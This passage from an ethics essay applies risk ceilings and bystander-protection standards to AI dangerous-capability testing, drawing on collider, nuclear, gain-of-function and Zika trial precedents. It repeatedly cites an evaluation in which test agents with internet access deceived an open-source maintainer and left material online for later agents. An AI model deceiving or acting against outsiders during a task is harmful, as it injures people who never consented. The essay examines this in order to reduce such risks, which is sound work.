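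A ceiling on catastrophic risk does not limit smaller harms. The maintainer in AISI's July evaluation faced an attempt at deception, and a limit set at a million deaths would not have applied to it. Anyone who wants a ceiling therefore also needs a standard for smaller harms.

### The first atomic test

The earliest known limit on the risk of ending the world comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

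The Manhattan Project exploded its first bomb in the Trinity test in July 1945. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere the following year. They found that the air would always lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, though they still recommended further work. Experimenters at Oak Ridge measured the fusion reaction in the 1950s and found it even less likely than Teller's team had assumed.

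In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck attributed the limit to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. She reported him as saying that the work would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about 3 in 1 million, and that the calculation came out slightly lower. Kent points out that nobody could derive such a figure from the written analysis. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes Bethe's objection from 1976: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Bethe later told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large.

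With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, Compton's limit allowed an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Compton also told Buck that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of humanity. Taken literally, that implies a limit of zero. The episode is a poor precedent because the limit and the estimate apparently came from the same person, and the estimate fell conveniently just below the limit.

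### Particle colliders

Physicists had a more careful argument about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000. Some people feared that its collisions would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert the whole planet into more of itself. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued that established physics ruled this out. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have produced similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

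According to Kent, the evidence from the Moon put the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten-year life below 1 in 100,000 on the most cautious assumptions and below 2 in 100 billion on the least cautious. Another team, led by Arnon Dar, used the rate at which stars explode to derive a bound of 2 in 100 million, which they called "safe and stringent".

Kent multiplied Dar's bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The most cautious of the Moon bounds allowed 60,000 expected deaths. These figures are upper bounds rather than estimates, and Kent accepts that on current theory the true risk is zero. But anybody who relies on a bound alone has to be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is as high as the bound allows.

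Jaffe and colleagues first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They dropped the phrase after Kent objected, and in the revised review they declined to say what limit would be acceptable.

Kent tried to fill that gap by borrowing a limit from radiation safety. British guidelines on nuclear waste aimed to keep the chance of an accident that might kill about five people below 1 in 1 million per year. Scaling this up so that the expected number of deaths stays the same gives

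1 in 1 million × (5 ÷ 6 billion) ≈ 1 in 1 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) per year

Kent considers even this limit too lenient, because people are usually more averse to one enormous loss than to many small ones. If humanity could otherwise last another billion years at roughly its present size, extinction would mean the loss of about 10 million times as many lives, and the limit would fall to 10⁻²² per year.

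Critics replied that this calculation ignores the benefits of physics. Kent partly agrees, but answers that the comparison with 120 certain deaths already accounts for them, because people would reject the experiment even knowing the benefits. Some physicists involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, instead discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk would be acceptable if it were smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in 1 billion per year. This applies the daily-life benchmark to the whole species and has the same weakness. As Kent says, an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that everyone dies eventually.

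CERN did not set a numerical ceiling on catastrophic risk when it prepared the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic-ray collisions across the visible universe had already amounted to about 10³¹ complete LHC programmes. They concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat" and gave no overall probability of disaster. AI testers can't make this kind of argument, because unfiltered agents have no natural equivalent that has existed for billions of years.

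### Limits in ordinary industry

Safety regulators routinely use numerical limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its criteria for nuclear power in 1988 and later set out a general version in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The scheme divides risk into three regions. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, and a risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Engineers call this "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The word "grossly" makes it stricter than Learned Hand's negligence formula, which requires a precaution only if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

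For a member of the public, the upper limit in the British nuclear industry is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per plant per year, and the lower limit is 1 in 1 million. The Health and Safety Executive has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It treats an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. Individual standards lack this feature, which shows that a regulator can set limits based on the size of a disaster as well as the risk to each person.

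At that limit, the expected loss is 0.01 deaths per year. For a disaster that killed 8 billion people, the same expected loss would require a ceiling of about 1 in 800 billion per year. Kent derived a ceiling roughly 1,000 times stricter in much the same way from a different British rule. HSE did not design its criterion for human extinction, so neither result has much authority, but the gap between them shows how much the ceiling depends on which rule one scales up.

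Regulators disagree with each other too. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable frequencies from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have set them by systematically comparing costs and benefits. The limits are therefore less well justified than they look, though the public can at least see them and argue about them.

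People who have named or discussed a limit on the risk of human extinction disagree even more. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that a 2% chance of extinction might be worth accepting for the benefits of advanced AI.

| Limit | Maximum chance of extinction | Expected deaths among the living |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, for AI | 2% in total | 160 million |
| Compton, as Buck reported it | 3 in 1 million, for the bomb project | 7,000 |
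| Dar's bound for RHIC | 2 in 100 million over ten years | 120 |
| "Asteroid test" | 1 in 1 billion per year | 6 per year |
| Kent, without future lives | 1 in 1 quadrillion per year | 0.000006 per year |

The numbers differ partly because people expected different benefits. Aaronson was thinking of answers to humanity's greatest questions, and Compton was thinking of a world war. But a ceiling that rises with the expected benefit is no longer really a ceiling, and begins to look like a numerical version of the reasonable-risk standard.

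### The dispute over pandemic pathogens

The closest precedent for dangerous-capability experiments is research that makes viruses more transmissible. In work made public in 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier altered a bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Like an AI tester, Fouchier wanted to know whether something dangerous was possible, and the people who might die if the virus escaped had no part in the experiment.

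In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby estimated the danger of such work by multiplying three quantities:

expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

American records suggested that a laboratory operating at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had about a 0.2% chance of an infection each year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, which implies that 5% to 50% of infections would cause one. Their final estimate was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

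Fouchier's estimate was about 2,000 times lower than the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Klotz (2015), in comments to the US government, quotes Fouchier's claim that a laboratory infection would occur "less frequently than once every 1 million years". Fouchier based this on ten workers, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of infection per year.

The two sides disagreed mainly about which laboratories to count. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of high-containment laboratories in general, while Fouchier made an estimate for one laboratory with precautions beyond the normal requirements. Both choices are defensible, because an average includes laboratories worse run than Fouchier's, but people who run a laboratory are likely to overrate their own precautions. Critics pointed to recent escapes from high-level containment at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as evidence that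 good facilities fail too.

Klotz mainly objected that Fouchier defended the low probability without addressing the deaths it implied. Putting Fouchier's infection rate into Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation, with everything else unchanged, gives about 1 to 700 expected deaths per laboratory-year. That is far fewer than 1.4 million, but a laboratory that was certain to kill even one member of the public every year would probably be shut down. Fouchier could reply that the rest of the calculation was also too pessimistic.

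Expected deaths also depend heavily on the virus's assumed fatality rate. Klotz (2019) calculated 8,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year with one rate and 109 with another, a difference of about 80 times. Nobody can safely find out which rate is right, since that would mean infecting people.

A ceiling would not have ended this dispute. If the limit on the risk of starting a pandemic were 1 in 1 million per laboratory-year, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate would exceed it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. With Fouchier's infection rate and the same chance of onward spread, the laboratory's risk would be well below the limit. Still, the calculation showed exactly where the two sides disagreed, which a general argument about whether the research was reasonable might not have done.

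### Numbers in AI frameworks

Koessler and colleagues made the first detailed proposal to apply such limits to frontier AI. A limit might be, for example, that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds of this kind and use them to help set capability thresholds, which describe what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. Companies would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

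Koessler and colleagues chose this indirect approach because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know about their models, and governments, which know about terrorists and criminals. The researchers concluded that a risk threshold should inform a decision but not determine it, at least until the estimates improve. Their proposal is weaker than a ceiling because a company could exceed the threshold and still go ahead after considering other factors.

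Most AI policy has stayed close to that position. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes OpenAI's original framework as grading models low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas and taking the worst grade as the overall one. OpenAI's 2025 revision described severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but that description sets no limit on how likely such harm may be.

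Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, either as a number or as a description. They must then define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, optionally adding risk estimates, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Code lets each developer decide what level of risk is acceptable and sets no maximum probability.

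None of these documents sets a separate limit for experiments. They cover developing, using and releasing models, and they use dangerous-capability tests to determine a model's tier. One could infer from the Code's wording that an evaluation is part of "development", so that the duty to keep risks acceptable covers it. This would not help much, because a tier describes the model, not the test conditions. A model would be in the same tier whether it was tested on a sealed network or on the open internet, although the second test is far more dangerous.

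Another drawback of using capability thresholds for this purpose is that developers usually have to run the test to learn whether a model has crossed one, and by then the test may already have caused harm. A limit on risk could apply beforehand, since a team can use older models and the experiment's design to make at least a rough estimate of the risk.

### Sharing one ceiling

Suppose that a government adopts a ceiling of 1 in 1 million per year for a disaster that kills a million people, and that testers plan 200 experiments with some conceivable path to such a disaster. Divided equally, the ceiling allows each experiment

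1 in 1 million ÷ 200 = 5 in 1 billion

The chance that at least one experiment goes wrong can't exceed the sum of their individual chances, even if the risks are connected. So if each experiment's actual risk stays within its share, the year's total stays within the ceiling.

If a disaster killed exactly a million people, the expected loss would be one death per year across all 200 experiments. If it killed everyone, the same ceiling would allow 8,000 expected deaths per year, or 40 per experiment. A government would therefore need a much lower ceiling for extinction than for a disaster that killed a million people.

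Equal shares are simple but wasteful, because a test of an unfiltered agent may need more of the allowance than a written quiz about chemistry. The government could give ten especially valuable experiments 90 in 1 billion each, which would leave about 1 in 2 billion for each of the other 190. American regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in 1 million for debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the same total but lets a launch company decide where to reduce the risk.

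The allowance for each experiment also shrinks as testing expands. With 400 experiments a year, it falls to 2.5 in 1 billion. Industrial limits often avoid this problem by not dividing up a total. American aviation rules limit certain catastrophic failures to 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year, this would allow one such failure about every 20 years, and twice as much flying would allow twice as many. The public can accept that when the worst outcome is a plane crash, but it makes less sense for a disaster that humanity might not survive.

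Several laboratories can together exceed a ceiling while each believes it has complied. If five each assume that the whole 1 in 1 million is theirs, the total risk may reach 5 in 1 million. Häggström makes the same point about releasing models. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for one new model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for those of every competitor, and after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive (the chance of surviving 35 releases is just under half).

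A numerical ceiling therefore requires a central body to keep a running total of the risk from every relevant experiment, including those that companies would rather keep secret. No such total appears to exist for AI experiments. The body would also need a rule for dividing up the allowed risk. Under first come, first served, laboratories would rush to test early in the year, and a fixed share for each company would be unfair to newcomers and independent evaluators. A laboratory in a country that hadn't joined the scheme could use up the whole allowance by itself.

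A related problem, identified by Koessler and colleagues, is that companies may measure only the risk they add to what competitors will create anyway. Each may then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A common account would help only if companies couldn't use their competitors' risks to excuse their own.

### When the reasoning behind the number is wrong

A limit of 5 in 1 billion is useful only if somebody can tell whether an experiment meets it. Trial and error can't show this, because even if every run were independent, a team would need about 600 million runs without a disaster to be 95% confident. The estimate has to come from an argument about how the experiment works, and that argument may be wrong.

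Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters so much for tiny probabilities. A safety report that puts the risk at 1 in 1 billion really gives the risk on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If 1 in 1,000 arguments like this one is flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the second half of the formula comes to 1 in 1 million. The true risk is then about 1,000 times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

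Experts make serious mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked how much one form of lithium would add, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Dar's argument about RHIC had around 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, far larger than the 2 in 100 million the argument was meant to establish.

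Five years after the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if planets were often destroyed, anyone able to look at the evidence would be on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still found a risk below 1 in 1 trillion per year.

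This argument is strongest against the strictest ceilings. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC's safety reviewers, spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole would cause a disaster. The chance of an error in the reasoning behind such a number is vastly greater than the number itself. Hardly any argument is reliable enough to show that an experiment meets Kent's own ceiling of 10⁻¹⁵ either, so that ceiling comes close to banning any experiment where a disaster is physically plausible.

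It is also hard to show that an experiment meets the shared ceiling. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a team's safety argument for an AI experiment is flawed. To stay below 5 in 1 billion, the team must show that even if the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster would be less than 1 in 200,000. Splitting the ceiling among more experiments makes this harder, because the allowance for each one shrinks while the chance of a flawed argument stays the same.

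Ord and colleagues think a team can reduce this problem by adding a second argument that would still hold if the first one failed. The best analysis of black holes at the LHC did this. It argued first that the black holes would evaporate. If any were stable, they would keep an electric charge and get stuck in ordinary matter, so cosmic rays would already have exposed the danger. If that argument failed too, the survival of dense stars would still rule out rapid destruction of the Earth.

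An AI team could combine a sealed network, a monitor that stops the agent and a version of the model without the most dangerous knowledge. If each safeguard failed independently 1 time in 1,000, all three would fail together 1 time in 1 billion, which is within the allowance. But they may not fail independently, because all three could rest on the same belief about what the model can do. Even a 1 in 100,000 chance that this belief is wrong and that disaster follows would be 2,000 times the allowance.

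This reasoning doesn't forbid every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that not dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster. The same argument covers most dangerous-capability experiments. A written biology test on a closed system, for example, has no obvious path to a million deaths, so its risk needs no precise calculation. The difficulty arises for the few experiments that do have such a path.

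Defenders of numerical limits reply that decision-makers always have to work with poor numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to treat warnings of catastrophe, points out that the probabilities used in risk management are often imprecise, contested and drawn from experts' qualitative judgements. When a choice is unavoidable, decision-makers have nothing better to use, and doing nothing is one of the options. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to drop numbers altogether, but a weaker defence of a strict ceiling, because a rough estimate can support a judgement without being precise enough to distinguish 4 in 1 billion from 6 in 1 billion.

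A rough estimate is often enough, though. If a team's plausible range for the risk of a proposed experiment is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, even the low end exceeds the ceiling of 5 in 1 billion, so the team doesn't need to refine the figures. If the range is 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 1 million, the ceiling lies inside it, and the team knows which part of its argument to strengthen or which part of the experiment to change. If the range stays that wide, the experiment would fail Kent's rule for collider bounds, because the team would have to be willing to go ahead even if the true risk were 1 in 1 million.

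## Whether third parties are owed the same protection as participants

Researchers running a risky medical study explain the dangers to healthy volunteers, turn away people who would be at special risk, watch for side effects and let volunteers leave. Bystanders, the people outside the study whom it endangers, usually get none of these protections. Ethicists have not settled whether the difference is justified. Eyal, Kimmelman and colleagues (2019), in *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials*, reviewed research guidelines, regulations and scholarship and found that some sources barely consider bystanders while others protect them more than participants.

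Third parties can't have exactly the same protection as participants, because much of a participant's protection comes from being able to refuse. The dispute is over what, if anything, should replace that ability. Nearly all of the literature concerns medicine, so applying it to AI tests is an extrapolation. Two useful cases for comparing the positions are a cyber evaluation like AISI's in July, which could affect the maintainer of an open-source project, and the theft of an unfiltered model that gives real help with a pathogen, which could endanger millions of people.

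### The gap in the American rules

The Common Rule's approval criteria cover only risks to subjects, but SACHRP notes that the American regulations refer to outsiders in two other places. Institutions must have procedures for reporting "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others", which helps a bystander only after something has gone wrong. In research on pregnant women, a committee must also consider the fetus. If the study offers no direct benefit to the woman or the fetus, the risk to the fetus must be no more than minimal, and the researchers must be seeking important knowledge that they can't get any other way. American rules therefore strictly limit the risk to one kind of third party, but not to neighbours, relatives or strangers.

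The criteria also tell committees to ignore the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, which is sensible for most social science. If a study finds that a welfare programme doesn't work, the government may cut it. A committee that could weigh that outcome would be deciding which findings the public may have. SACHRP gives the example of a study of aggression in the younger brothers of young offenders. A committee may consider whether the study will stigmatise their families, but not whether politicians will respond by putting such families under surveillance.

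The exclusion is more worrying if it also covers attackers who copy a published elicitation method, although a committee could argue that an attack within days of publication is hardly a long-range effect. SACHRP would also let a committee consider direct and immediate harm from publishing results, though its examples are loss of privacy, stigma and legal risk. Theft of an unfiltered model more clearly falls outside the exclusion, because the thief takes the model itself rather than the researchers' findings.

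### SACHRP's four questions

In March 2022 SACHRP recommended that committees identify and try to minimise risks to non-subjects, but only when those risks are greater than minimal. It was especially concerned about people who may not know of the risk and can't protect themselves. Under this recommendation, a committee that finds a greater than minimal risk must examine it but may still approve the study.

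SACHRP suggested judging a risk by its probability, its magnitude, whether anyone could foresee it, and how directly the harm follows from the research (its causal proximity). If researchers infect a volunteer who then infects a relative at home, the relative's illness is causally close to the study, but a rare toxic reaction to the drug a doctor uses to treat the relative is not.

The danger to the maintainer scores high on most of these. In July, agents acted against outsiders in about 8% of runs, a sustained deception is worse than an everyday nuisance, and nobody stood between the agent and its target. Foreseeability is less clear. SACHRP says that a risk isn't foreseeable if it has never occurred and earlier experience gives no ground for predicting it, even if it later turns out to be common. Before July a tester might have offered this defence, but it would have been weak because everybody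 knew that the models were becoming more capable. Now that agents have acted against outsiders, no tester can offer it.

The theft of the pathogen model would cause enormous harm, and it is foreseeable because thieves have already targeted evaluators' access keys. But the harm depends on what the thief chooses to do, so its causal proximity is low. SACHRP would exclude harms that depend on such a chain of events from a committee's concern, even if they are foreseeable.

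That seems the wrong answer for this case. A laboratory that left a deadly virus in an unlocked fridge could hardly excuse itself by saying that the thief chose to steal it. Causal proximity is a poor measure of what researchers owe the public, though it is a reasonable way to stop ethics committees from taking on every social problem, which was one of SACHRP's aims. Australia's national guidelines offer a better model in their chapter on transplanting animal organs into people. As SACHRP quotes them, committees should consider the danger to close contacts and other non-participants, including "the potential for catastrophic harm" if an animal disease spread.

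### Near-zero risk

The strictest position in recent use comes from a dispute about the Zika virus, which is usually mild in adults but can severely damage a fetus. In 2016 researchers proposed infecting healthy volunteers to study a vaccine, and two US government institutes asked an independent panel whether this could be ethical. The panel concluded that such a trial could be acceptable in principle but was premature (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017, *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials*).

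The panel considered the known risks to volunteers comparable to those of early drug trials. It was much stricter about third parties, writing that "risks to them are only reasonable if they can be reduced to near-zero", because they generally can't know about the risk, protect themselves from it or consent to it. It also thought that the public reacts especially badly to involuntary risks, so an accident could damage trust in vaccine research as a whole. Franklin Miller, a member of the panel, had argued alongside Steven Joffe against any fixed limit on the risks that consenting adults may take. That view is compatible with the panel's stricter standard for third parties if consent is what makes high risks acceptable.

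The panel based its "near-zero" standard partly on other infection studies. Researchers who infect volunteers with malaria or dengue can isolate them until tests show no infection, which almost eliminates the risk to outsiders. With Zika, nobody knew how long isolation would have to last. Upper estimates ran to six months, whereas most infection studies confine people for ten days at most. The panel considered enrolling only women, because researchers could screen and counsel them directly, while a male volunteer might infect a pregnant partner who had never heard of the study. *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases* reports that later evidence put the infectious period at roughly 30 days. This made the standard easier to meet, so it did not rule out the trial permanently.

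The panel did not say how close to zero is close enough. IRB Advisor's *Researcher*, an interview with a scientist named Durbin who favoured the trials, gives some figures to work with. Durbin pointed out that more than 40,000 travel-related cases of Zika had led to only about 40 sexual transmissions, or 1 in 1,000. Suppose that a trial infects 50 people at that rate of transmission, and that one in 20 of the partners they infect is pregnant. The panel cites an American registry in which 6% of infected pregnancies involved birth defects. The expected number of affected babies is then

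50 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 × 6% = 0.00015

or about 1 chance in 6,700, before the researchers take any precautions. The true figure could be higher, because many infections cause no symptoms and go uncounted. Some people would call 1 in 6,700 near-zero, and others would not accept it for a stranger's child.

AISI's July evaluation fails this standard under any interpretation. A test on a sealed network could pass, since the seal would protect outsiders as a volunteer's isolation ward does. The comparison is imperfect because a volunteer eventually stops being infectious, but disconnecting an agent may not end the danger to outsiders. In July, one agent left material online that later agents used.

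A near-zero rule is ambiguous in a way that mattered little for Zika but matters for the pathogen model. If a theft has a 1 in 1 million chance of causing 10 million deaths, the probability of harm is near zero but the expected loss is ten lives. The rule has to specify which of the two it limits. If it limits only the probability, it could allow an experiment with a far larger expected loss than the Zika study the panel turned down.

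### Ordinary life or reasonable risk

A rule against imposing any risk on outsiders would stop almost all research. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, observes that practically any clinical trial burdens people who aren't in it, if only by making it harder to park near the hospital. Outside research, too, drivers impose a tiny risk of death on pedestrians and new tenants impose noise on the neighbours below, and neither group has to ask permission.

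This suggests limiting the risk to third parties to the level found in ordinary life. Binik defends that limit for children in research by arguing that people reasonably trade some safety for a meaningful life, and the argument could extend to third parties. But ordinary risks are mostly mutual. Pedestrians often drive too, so they gain from a rule that lets people drive. In AISI's tests of unfiltered agents, a small number of testers impose the risk on everyone else. Open-source maintainers may gain from what a test reveals, but they don't expose AISI's staff to a similar risk.

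A limit at this level would rule out the July design for the same reasons as the minimal-risk ceiling. But it could easily permit the pathogen test, because no single person would face an unusual risk.

An attack with a 1 in 100 chance of success adds the same danger whether a maintainer faces one other attack that week or fifty, so frequent attacks on maintainers don't make a tester's extra one negligible. Infection researchers have debated the same question. For *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings* (2020), Jamrozik and Selgelid interviewed 45 scientists and ethicists, some of whom thought a small risk of passing on a disease was negligible where the disease was already common. Jamrozik and Selgelid expect others to consider every extra transmission serious. In discussing risks to participants, they warn that the absolute size of the increase is what counts and that a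 high background risk may itself be unjust, and both warnings apply to maintainers too.

Holly Fernandez Lynch, who was also on the Zika panel, has since made a preliminary case for a more flexible standard. She compares bystanders with research participants who cannot consent. American rules usually allow those participants to be exposed to only minimal risk, while tort law lets people impose "reasonable" risks on strangers outside research. Fernandez Lynch argues that if a participant and a bystander face similar risks and neither has consented, they may be entitled to the same protection. But risks from research may not be special in kind, since an injury from a van carrying laboratory samples is no worse than one from a van carrying bread. If so, the general rule should apply, and "reasonable" may be the better limit for both groups.

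Fernandez Lynch leaves open whether the existing rules are morally sound and whether the two standards would lead to different decisions in practice. In AI testing they could. The monitored cyber test in the earlier negligence example was reasonable, even though it had a 55% chance of letting at least one attack through to a stranger, which is far above minimal risk. The reasonable-risk standard also handles the pathogen model better than a limit based on the risks of each person's daily life, because it weighs the total expected deaths, so a team would have to pay for strong security even if the risk to each person were tiny.

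If equal treatment under the proposal means that risks need only be "reasonable" for everyone who hasn't consented, children and unconscious patients lose the minimal-risk ceiling that now protects them. Giving bystanders that same ceiling would also achieve equality, and people who distrust researchers' estimates of the value of their own studies will probably prefer this.

### Whether it matters that researchers use participants

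Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, argues that participants have a stronger claim to refuse risk than bystanders do. Researchers use participants as a means to knowledge, so they normally need participants' consent before exposing them to any substantial risk. Researchers can also endanger bystanders, but they don't use them, so Walen concludes that bystanders' consent is more often unnecessary, even when the risks are similar. Researchers still need a good enough reason to endanger a bystander.

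A rough way to distinguish participants from third parties is to ask what the researchers would lose if the person weren't there. A drug trial produces nothing without participants, but a trial of a gene therapy that might spread from a patient to a nurse would go just as well if the nurse were immune.

Whether the software maintainer was owed the same protection as a participant depends on why the testers opened the internet connection. If they only wanted the agent to download tools, the maintainer was a bystander, and the test would have gone better without one. If they wanted to see what an agent does when it can reach real people, those people were part of the experiment. AISI said both that the agent needed tools and that a real attacker would have internet access, so the case is mixed. Researchers learned a lot from how the agents treated the maintainer, but learning from an accident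 isn't the same as planning to use someone. A team that repeated the July design to collect more such data would be using maintainers, and on Walen's view would normally need their consent.

If a thief stole a model and used it to attack people, the victims would clearly be bystanders, since they contribute nothing to the experiment. The largest group facing the worst harm would then have the weaker veto. Many readers will find that hard to accept. From much the same facts, the Zika panel concluded instead that bystanders need especially strong protection, because they get no warning and no chance to protect themselves.

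The disagreement is about the purpose of a participant's veto. Bystanders have little need of a veto if it is meant to stop researchers from treating people as tools, but they need it as much as participants do if it is meant to give people control over the dangers they face. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* describes a different basis for the veto, which is that rules allowing people to refuse tend to maximise well-being in the long run. On that basis, bystanders should have a veto only if it would do more good than harm.

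Giving every bystander a veto would do a great deal of harm, and may not even be coherent. Steel imagines someone who must either drive, which slightly endangers a pedestrian, or stay at home, which slightly raises the chance that the floor collapses onto a neighbour. If the pedestrian and the neighbour could each veto the risk to them, the person would have no permissible option. AI testers can face a similar choice, since running a live test endangers a maintainer, while skipping it may endanger the users of a model that nobody has properly checked. But testers usually have a third option, such as running the test on a sealed network, and they can appeal to the dilemma only when they don't.

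The bioethicist Nir Eyal has used the protection of bystanders to question whether there should be any upper limit on the risks to participants. One way to make such an argument is to imagine a committee that approves a study that gives a bystander a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, but forbids an informed volunteer in the same study to accept a 1 in 500 chance. If the knowledge is valuable enough to justify the bystander's risk without consent, it is strange that it doesn't justify twice that risk with consent. The comparison doesn't show which decision was wrong, so a defender of upper limits can reply that the committee should have rejected the bystander's risk as well.

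In AI testing, a consistent standard would probably allow more risk to informed volunteers and less to outsiders. For instance, novices could agree to be the targets of a test agent's deceptions after testers had properly explained what might happen.

Researchers can start protecting third parties before the theory is resolved. Eyal (2019), in *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies*, considers trials in which people with HIV stop their treatment and may then infect their sexual partners. Eyal recommends a "low-hanging fruit" approach until ethicists are more certain about what researchers owe those partners. For a cyber evaluation, the obvious candidates are download-only connections, live monitoring, and an explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. These steps are justified under all of the positions above, because they are easy to take and barely weaken the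 results.

### Many small risks

Limits on the risk to each person run into trouble when an experiment endangers very large numbers of people. Suppose that each of 10 million people faces a 1 in 1 million chance of death. The expected number of deaths is

10 million × 1 in 1 million = 10

This holds however the deaths are related. They might be independent, as when a stolen hacking tool causes scattered failures in medical devices, or they might occur together, as when a pathogen kills either everybody in the group or nobody.

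| | Independent deaths | All or nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody dies | About 1 in 22,000 | 999,999 in 1 million |
| Chance that all 10 million die | Practically none | 1 in 1 million |

If the deaths are independent, the experiment is almost certain to kill somebody, and it will usually kill between 4 and 17 people. If everyone would die in the same event, the experiment will almost certainly kill nobody, but it could kill all 10 million people. Real dangers often fall between these two cases. For example, if the 10 million people live in 10,000 towns of 1,000, and each town has a separate 1 in 1 million chance of losing everyone, there is about a 1% chance that at least one town is lost.

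A limit on each person's risk can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the first row of the table. It doesn't account for how many people are at risk, or whether one person's death makes another's more likely. All three experiments pass a limit of 1 in 1 million. An experiment that exposed a billion people to that risk would also pass, with 1,000 expected deaths.

The limit also gives testers an incentive to spread the danger over more people. Ten expected deaths among 100 people would mean a 10% risk for each, which no committee would allow. An experiment with the same ten expected deaths among 10 million people would comply, because each person's risk would be only 1 in 1 million. Risks that comply individually can also add up. If 100 such experiments a year exposed the same 10 million people, each person's annual risk would be about 1 in 10,000, the most that British nuclear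 regulators normally tolerate for a member of the public from one plant, and about 1,000 deaths would be expected each year.

There is a serious argument that the size of the group shouldn't matter. A 1 in 1 million risk of death is no worse for you when strangers face it too. If the testing programme also lowers everybody's risk of dying from released models by 3 in 1 million, each person is safer overall by 2 in 1 million, and it would be rational for all of them to agree to the testing. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* notes that even Kant, when he discusses consent, asks only whether a person could possibly consent, not whether they did.

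But this argument works only if the testers can't get the same protection from a safer design, and only if the people at risk are the ones who benefit. It also rests only on how the decision looks beforehand. Afterwards, the families of ten dead people will want to know why the testers went ahead when they were practically certain to kill someone, and it is a weak defence that nobody knew which ten would die. Anyone who gives this complaint great weight may even regard the independent deaths as worse than the small chance of a catastrophe.

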